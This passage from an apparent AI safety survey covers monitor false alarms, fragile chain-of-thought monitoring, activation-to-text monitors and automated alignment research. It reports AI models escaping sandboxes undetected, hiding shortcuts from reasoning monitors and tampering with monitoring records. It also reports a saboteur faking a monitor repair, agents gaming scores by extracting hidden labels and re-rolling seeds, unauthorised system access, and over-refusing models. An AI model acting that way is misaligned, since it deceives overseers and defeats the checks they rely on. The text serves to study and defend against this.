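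Because so many alarms are false, a person has to review each one before treating the session as harmful. At five minutes per case, the 1,009 alarms would take one person about two working weeks. This is still much better than having no monitor, since a person who read 1,009 sessions at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one harmful session. But the reviewer will see roughly 111 false alarms for every true one, and may start dismissing them out of habit. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a third of the true alarms, the whole system catches six out of ten harmful sessions, although the monitor flagged nine.

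A less sensitive monitor would give people fewer sessions to read but would miss more harmful ones. A developer can instead have a slower, more expensive model reread the flagged sessions. If this second model clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine true ones, people have about 58 cases to read. As with panels of judge models, the gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, and people never see the true alarms that the second model clears.

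False alarms are more disruptive when the monitor can block actions. An agent may take 200 actions in a session. If the monitor checks each one separately and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, about 18% of harmless sessions will have at least one interruption (1 − 0.999^200). Users would soon ask the developer to turn the monitor off. Developers therefore have good reason to reserve automatic blocking for actions that would be hard to undo and actions with very high suspicion scores.

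The same monitor's alarms would be much more reliable where bad behaviour is common. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of a million training attempts. The monitor would catch 45,000 cases of cheating and raise only 950 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be right. Researchers could then rely on its count without reading every case. A monitor's accuracy figure therefore means little without an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs where the monitor will be used.

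### Why readable reasoning is useful and fragile

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave in text that people can read. For example, an agent may delete a log file to free disk space or to hide what it did. The deletion looks the same either way, but the chain of thought may reveal why, often before the agent deletes the file.

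Korbak and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write its steps down and does not adjust what it writes to suit a reader. Ordinary training does not guarantee either condition.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured both conditions indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining, and models with certain changes to the network's design, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. Developers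 mostly do these things to make models more capable, so they can't easily avoid them. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It calls the two measures imperfect, and a model that could solve a problem without written reasoning may still write everything down.

OpenAI had been more optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of this kind of control and found that leading models did poorly on it. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model available in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Control over reasoning therefore doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next, and developers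 have to measure it in each new model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in the passage that Cheng quotes, describes how training can directly damage readable reasoning. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also took account of the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

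If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning (112 of them silent) there were 1,260 at the end (about 459 silent), so the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Over the same period, a monitor that looked for discussion of cheating would have recorded a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though a single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Neither run contributed to a model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Turning a monitor's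 alarms about reasoning into a training penalty is risky for the same reason. The alarms would probably become less frequent whether or not the behaviour improved, and the developer could no longer tell whether it had. Fixing the task that rewarded the shortcut avoids this problem.

### Signs that monitoring is becoming harder

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might weaken. AISI then began tracking the relevant properties in models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reports the results, including that some of the properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

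In tests where models could not write down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model might now be able to work out a plan that would take a person half an hour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, although skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning.

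Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still had difficulty doing this throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models could do this when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it unprompted.

Another experiment used simulated sandboxes and a monitor that saw only the model's actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An unnamed newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, did so in 32%. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The other 55% of its attempts include some that failed to escape, so the 45% is not the monitor's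 miss rate. Part of the increase may come from models getting better at escaping rather than from the monitor getting worse. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Some models also behave differently when they think someone is watching. In one test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they learned that a monitor was present. If this also happens in ordinary use, a monitor could have less evidence to examine once the model learns of it.

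In line with the general trend, Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, though their reasoning still showed what they were doing. The evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

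AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or that requires long reasoning. This may include many of the most damaging cases, since an elaborate attack takes many steps. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Turning internal activity into text

If a model does more of its reasoning silently, a monitor can try to read its internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the increase in silent reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators of recent incidents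 also needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they could not always tell from the written record.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed one such tool at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The first receives a list of numbers from one point in the target's processing and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

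The description therefore has to be informative. If the numbers encode that the user is probably a nurse, a description that omits this will usually give a worse reconstruction, so training favours including it. Nobody knows what the target was "thinking", so it helps that this training doesn't need labelled examples of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested.

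When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Auditing agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production. Lindsey does not want them to be the main line of defence because they are not yet reliable enough. One reason may be that the autoencoder is rewarded for rebuilding the numbers, and nothing in its training directly requires the description to be true or even understandable. A description could contain a false detail that helps the second model rebuild the numbers, or leave out something important that makes little difference to the reconstruction. A reviewer might trust it too readily because it would still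 be fluent English.

False descriptions are also hard to detect. An engineer can check an alarm about a deleted file by looking for the file, but there is no comparable record of what a model believed. Long sessions make false alarms more likely because the tool could produce a description at tens of thousands of points, and each description could be wrong. For now, such a monitor seems best suited to flagging sessions for people to investigate by other means, or to cases where the actions look innocent and the reasoning is short.

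### Estimating what a monitor misses

Developers can easily measure how many of a monitor's alarms are false, because people can read the flagged sessions. It is much harder to find out how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. The most direct approach is to stage incidents and count how many the monitor catches. Researchers do this by having an agent carry out a harmful task in a safe environment, or by inserting records of bad behaviour among ordinary ones.

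A monitor's test results depend heavily on the incidents testers choose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which the same monitor missed as few as 0.2% of staged sabotage attempts in a standard test, and 23% after researchers prepared the attempts better. A developer who ran only the standard test would expect the monitor to miss one attempt in 500, but a more capable saboteur might get nearly one in four past it.

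Real incidents avoid some of this artificiality. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. It also discusses the incident at AISI. Developers can run a monitor on the records of such incidents to see whether it would have raised an alarm, and at which step. The timing matters because an alarm after the intrusion would help investigators but would not have protected the victim.

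However, few incidents are available to use. A monitor that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four of these about 6% of the time. Developers may also have designed the monitor with these cases in mind, in which case catching them would be weak evidence that it will catch the next one. Because somebody had to notice each known incident, a collection of them will include few of the kind that are hardest to notice.

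People can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. In the example of a million sessions, one harmful session remains among about 999,000 unflagged ones, and reviewers who read 10,000 of them would have a 1% chance of finding it. If they found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that the monitor had missed no more than 300 harmful sessions. But a monitor that caught 9 and missed 300 would have a catch rate of only 3%, and reviewers couldn't use this sample to distinguish it from one that catches 90%. Reading the sample would take one person about five months at five minutes per session.

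Reading the unflagged sessions with the highest scores is more productive, though it mainly finds cases that the monitor came close to flagging. A second monitor can also be run on the same sessions, and the overlap between the two used to estimate the total number of harmful sessions. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose the first monitor finds nine harmful sessions and the second finds eight, including seven of the first monitor's nine, or 78%. If the second monitor catches the same share of all harmful sessions, its eight finds suggest a total of about ten. But if both monitors miss the same kind of harm, the estimate will still be about ten, even if there are 100 more such sessions. The estimate is therefore most informative when the monitors come from different model families or are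 given different material.

Sabotage by the monitor itself would be harder still to measure. A monitor that did not flag one kind of session would look the same as one with nothing to flag, and if it recognised staged incidents, it could flag all of them and ignore the real ones. Developers can gain some protection by comparing its verdicts with those of an unrelated monitor and having people read the cases where the two disagree. An ordinary failure is easier to detect. In Anthropic's blind audit test, a saboteur disabled a safety monitor's detection functions and reported that it had repaired them. Testing the monitor on a few sessions it should flag would have exposed this within minutes, and a developer can repeat that check every day.

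## Automated research on problems with a measurable score

Auditors and monitors can show that a model misbehaves, but a developer still has to find a training method that fixes the problem, which usually means trying many ideas that fail. AI agents can now do much of this trial and error when the task is outcome-gradable, meaning a fixed measurement can score the result. An agent that proposes, runs and interprets such experiments is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). The most detailed evidence on how well AARs work comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026.

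### The research loop

An AAR begins by reading earlier papers and notes on what other agents have tried. It proposes a method, writes the code and trains a model with it. A separate program then scores the result. The AAR posts the score and the code where other agents can see them, chooses its next idea and starts again.

An agent trying to reduce sycophancy, for instance, might read that training a model on its own answers that don't flatter the user has worked before. It tries this with 500 examples and gets a small improvement. It then notices that the model still gives in when users claim to be experts, so it adds examples of this and trains again. A human researcher could do the same work, but could not repeat it 150 times in two days as an agent can.

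Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested a similar loop outside alignment in *PostTrainBench* (2026). They gave agents ten hours on one chip to make a small pretrained model score as high as possible on a single test. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. But on one test of writing correct commands for other software, an agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent only had to improve the model on that test, whereas Google needed its version to be good at many things. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. These agents are now several generations old, but newer ones have also done well on narrow targets and looked for ways to cheat.

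### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are much more capable than they are. Researchers can't yet study this directly, so OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) proposed an analogy in which a small model supervises a large one. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model at the level of GPT-2. The resulting model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, and did well even on hard problems the small model had got wrong.

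A student model can outperform its teacher because it already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly determine which of its abilities it uses. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student has no simple rule for reproducing them, but it may already be able to recognize a correct answer. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes if they follow a pattern. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examines this imitation of the teacher's errors as one of the things researchers need to understand before they can trust the approach.

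The experiment has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out. Researchers train a small model on correct labels to create the weak teacher. The teacher labels new examples, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling, the performance that the student could have reached with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

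PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. A student with a PGR of 1 can still make mistakes, and in this example it would be wrong 20% of the time.

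Researchers can calculate the PGR only because they have the correct labels, which they hide from the student. Nobody would have those labels for a model that was beyond human judgement. Researchers hope that methods that work in the analogy will also work for such a model.

### Nine agents and a human baseline

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which contained no correct labels, and sent its predictions to a remote server that returned the PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store.

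Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could invent methods, whereas the researchers tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test questions. The true figure for their best method is therefore probably somewhat below 0.97. But such luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the method also did well on mathematics problems that were not used in the search.

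Many of the agents' ideas were fairly simple. One method, which reached 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them. Another, which reached 0.78, combined the teacher's labels with the student's own opinion before training. Suppose the untrained student puts the chance that people prefer reply A at 70%, but the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is correct is

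(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards A, against the teacher's choice. The method then uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, recalculates the labels and repeats the process.

Giving each agent a different starting direction, even a vague one, made progress much faster. Without this, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In early trials, a fixed workflow made the agents less effective because it sent untested ideas straight to full training runs. Agents that could plan their own work tended to run a small experiment first.

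### Transfer to other tasks and a production model

To check whether the agents' methods worked beyond the data on which they were found, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

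Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the test provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The untrained production model barely favoured one reply over the other on most comparisons, which gave the method little information to use. If the student in the example above had put the chance of A at only 52%, the same calculation would give A a probability of about 42%, and the teacher's choice of B would stand. Wen and colleagues suspect that they could have got stronger preferences from the model, for example by letting it reason before it chose. They also conclude that agents tend to exploit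 features of the particular models and data they work with, and recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards.

### Shortcuts to a high score

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so the student could ignore the teacher. On coding problems, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that wrote them and which groups were usually right. They also wrote tests for the code, ran them and read off the answers. These tricks raise the PGR but defeat the purpose of the research, because weak supervision is only needed when people can't look up the right answer.

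Another shortcut was to exploit chance. A number called a seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models.

The agents even extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing individual predictions. On a test with 1,000 two-choice questions, for example, if the teacher and the ceiling model were 20 percentage points apart, changing one prediction would move accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. With enough submissions, they could have recovered every label.

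Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and cheated anyway. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Testing on less familiar data from the same field did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. The most common answer is often correct on harder mathematics problems, so a method that relies on it also passes the harder test. This is one reason Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences, where they had found fewer ways to cheat.

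### Ten known failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues moved from an analogy to ten faults that real models have: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The targets were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which still had plenty of room to improve. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the target's score on three to five tests, and the researchers kept another test hidden. Five of the ten were set up as follows.

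| Failure | Target model | What the agents' tests covered | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests disguised by role-play, rewording or added text | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | Instructions smuggled into text the model processes | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | Choices in text-based adventure games and similar scenarios | Games not used in the search |
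| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | Claims that a given document does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then locked the paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which ruled out the trick of changing one answer at a time.

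A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the hardest test.

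An extra experiment showed why the agents needed several tests. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one test, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On one test the team had not used, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap, and on another it widened the gap by 11.9%.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues selected methods for further testing. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the audits the researchers ran with Petri.

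The winning method for deception is a good example of what the agents produced. The target model had learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it tended to go along with a document that gave the capital as Sydney. The agent trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one. With only false statements, it might have learned to contradict everything.

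A better test score did not always mean better behaviour in an audit. Petri rated deceptive behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method in the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7, not meaningfully different from the middle one. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. Beyond that point, the agents may have been learning to do well on the tests, but Chen and colleagues point out that small models may also have little room left to become safer. They examined only four methods for each of two faults, too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

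All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following instructions, and half of them lowered its score by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the model's score for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell so far that the new score's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's. With only 200 to 300 questions per subject, a drop of 10 points could pass this check. It therefore ruled out a collapse in ability, but not a smaller loss that users would notice.

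### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. Each had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

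The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and try again, a serious handicap in this kind of work. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. An agent whose first attempt failed this way could change a setting and resubmit within the hour. A fairer comparison would have given the researchers the same chance, and Chen and colleagues say they do not consider theirs a direct comparison.

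The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The results on hidden tests and in audits show that the improvements were real, but not how large the agents' lead is after correcting for this selection.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure is an average over the best results of several runs. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Both methods worked in basically the same way, by training the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure.

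Even with these caveats, the cost comparison favours the agents. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would produce about 150 tested ideas for about $960, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200 and produce one untested idea.

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups ended with similar scores. Testing and revising seems to matter more than the quality of the first idea, at least on these problems. The agents also didn't need much originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. People still contributed a great deal to every run by choosing the faults, the tests and the rules.

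### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the full record of work on each of the 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. The monitors found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the code. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, through a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

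The true number may be higher because Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the suspected cases, also powered the agents and may have shared their view of what was acceptable. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors find cheating in this kind of work. Its test, HackBench, contains 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, some of them on weak-to-strong supervision. The agent cheated on its own in 41 records, and the researchers inserted the cheating into the other 128. A typical record is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a cheat. The monitor has to name the exact commands that are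 part of the cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false accusations.

HackBench sets a harder task than the one Chen and colleagues gave their monitors. A monitor that names the command next to the right one gets no credit, but a person who followed up would probably find the cheat. The result is still a reason to treat 39 as a minimum. It also makes close checks of the few winning methods more important, which a developer can do by reading their code and rerunning them with new seeds.

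### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want the reverse, where an existing model helps align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 help align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

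Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets against a Petri audit covering ten faults at once. The best dataset had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

Coming so close with so little data is impressive, but the comparison covers only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was working on, whereas Anthropic's full training has to address many other kinds of behaviour. Sonnet 5 had also optimised against the same audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would normally go through. The two models also had similar general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of capabilities,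 so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a model that is far more capable than its supervisor.

### Choosing what to measure

Together, the two studies show that current agents can find effective training methods quickly and cheaply when they have a reliable score to measure their progress. Anthropic says the weak-to-strong result does not mean today's models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because it deliberately chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate. Neither study shows whether a model with a high score is safe in ways that nobody measured.

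When ideas are easy to generate and test, deciding what to test for becomes the slowest part of the work. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when their agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Some were among the original ten faults, and others were new, such as harassment and the encouragement of self-harm. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 on the combined measure but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too readily. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it in advance, without which the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a high safety score.

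Agents are not yet good at designing tests themselves. Li and colleagues had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build tests for AI research agents. When Muse Spark worked alone, it built a test that was too easy to tell strong models apart, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. For a test on whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, a one-sentence instruction from a person lowered the score to 83.1, and detailed instructions with a selection of source material lowered it to 65.9.

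An agent can make a test hard by making it impossible, so Li and colleagues had AI judges reject invalid versions instead of relying on difficulty alone. The judges also found faults that the scores had not revealed, such as files that gave away the answers. The study included only one run without human help, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that people contribute most when they specify both what to measure and how to measure it.

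Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong study, thinks that measurable problems cover a large part of alignment research. His examples in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) are weak-to-strong supervision, which can be scored with the PGR; the alignment of released models, which automated audits can measure; and control, which developers can test with simulated attacks. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise for it and revising it until it is hard to exploit. Experience with rubrics in ordinary training suggests that this could take many rounds. Some research may never have a usable score, and Bowkis and colleagues expect automated work on it to be convincing but contain errors that nobody notices.

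Even with a good score, an agent could do harm through effects that the score doesn't measure. An honest mistake usually does little harm, because a bad method scores poorly and nobody uses it. But an agent attempting sabotage could write training data that reduces flattery and also teaches the model something that none of the tests cover. It could also withhold its best ideas, which would look like ordinary failure. Developers could check for sabotage by giving the same problem to agents built on an unrelated model and by auditing the winning model for behaviour outside the original tests.

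Some faults also take too long to measure for this kind of search. In the August study, 150 attempts at half an hour each took about 75 hours of training. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, 150 attempts would need 300 days of testing, or 60 days with five running at once. Chen and colleagues therefore expect slower progress on such faults than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, so agents can save the long tests for their most promising ideas.

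## Automated research without a reliable score

Automated alignment researchers could try 150 training methods in two days because people had already decided how to score the methods. Much alignment research has no such score. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) gives two examples of problems that are hard to turn into a number: some kinds of resistance to attack, and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

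A developer may want to know whether its next model will admit its own mistakes when nobody can check. Someone has to choose this question over others, design a test, decide what the result implies about the model in ordinary use, and weigh that result against everything else known about the model. An AI agent can attempt all of this, but neither the agent nor the person reviewing its work has a score for how well it did each step.

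### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks have none and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. A lack of clear criteria doesn't by itself make a task hard to supervise. For example, nobody can state exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably and can train a model to do the same.

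A task is hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval is then weak evidence that the work is correct, and a model trained on that approval learns the reviewer's mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues use the history of science to argue that research is full of such tasks. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because experiments kept exposing wrong ideas. This process has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. These examples show that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often researchers misjudge the kind of work that alignment needs.

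### How honest research could end in a wrong assessment

The decision to release a model depends on an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues see the main danger as scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An assessment could be a long formal document or something as informal as a survey of the developer's research staff.

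In one imagined scenario, each model in a chain helps to assess the next. At first, agents run the experiments and people decide what the results mean. Even then, an agent testing a model for bad behaviour chooses which situations to build, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in its report. Later, agents also invent the measures and assemble the assessment, while people review the work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. A flaw in a measure would then affect every study that used it. A model that passed would help to assess its successor, so one wrong assessment could lead to more.

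These errors can occur without any agent sabotaging the research. A single paper might conclude that a model is honest because it scored well on an honesty test, when the model had recognised the test. The overall assessment can also be wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, because it treats a doubt the papers share as if it were independent in each.

The argument's starting point seems sound. A developer can't give a very capable model the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Auditing and monitoring both have this limitation.

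The field may still be able to learn from its mistakes. In most sciences, later work corrects earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone notices the error. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the attack during AISI's security tests both revealed faults in models without causing a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the risk is low with models less capable than people, and that current models' misalignment is often easy to catch.

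This conclusion therefore depends on some later model being dangerous enough that even one serious error would be unacceptable, and different enough from earlier models that experience with them doesn't prevent such an error. If capabilities grow gradually, developers should first see many less harmful failures that serve as warnings. Those warnings will help less if a model becomes able to hide the behaviour that would have revealed the danger.

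### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

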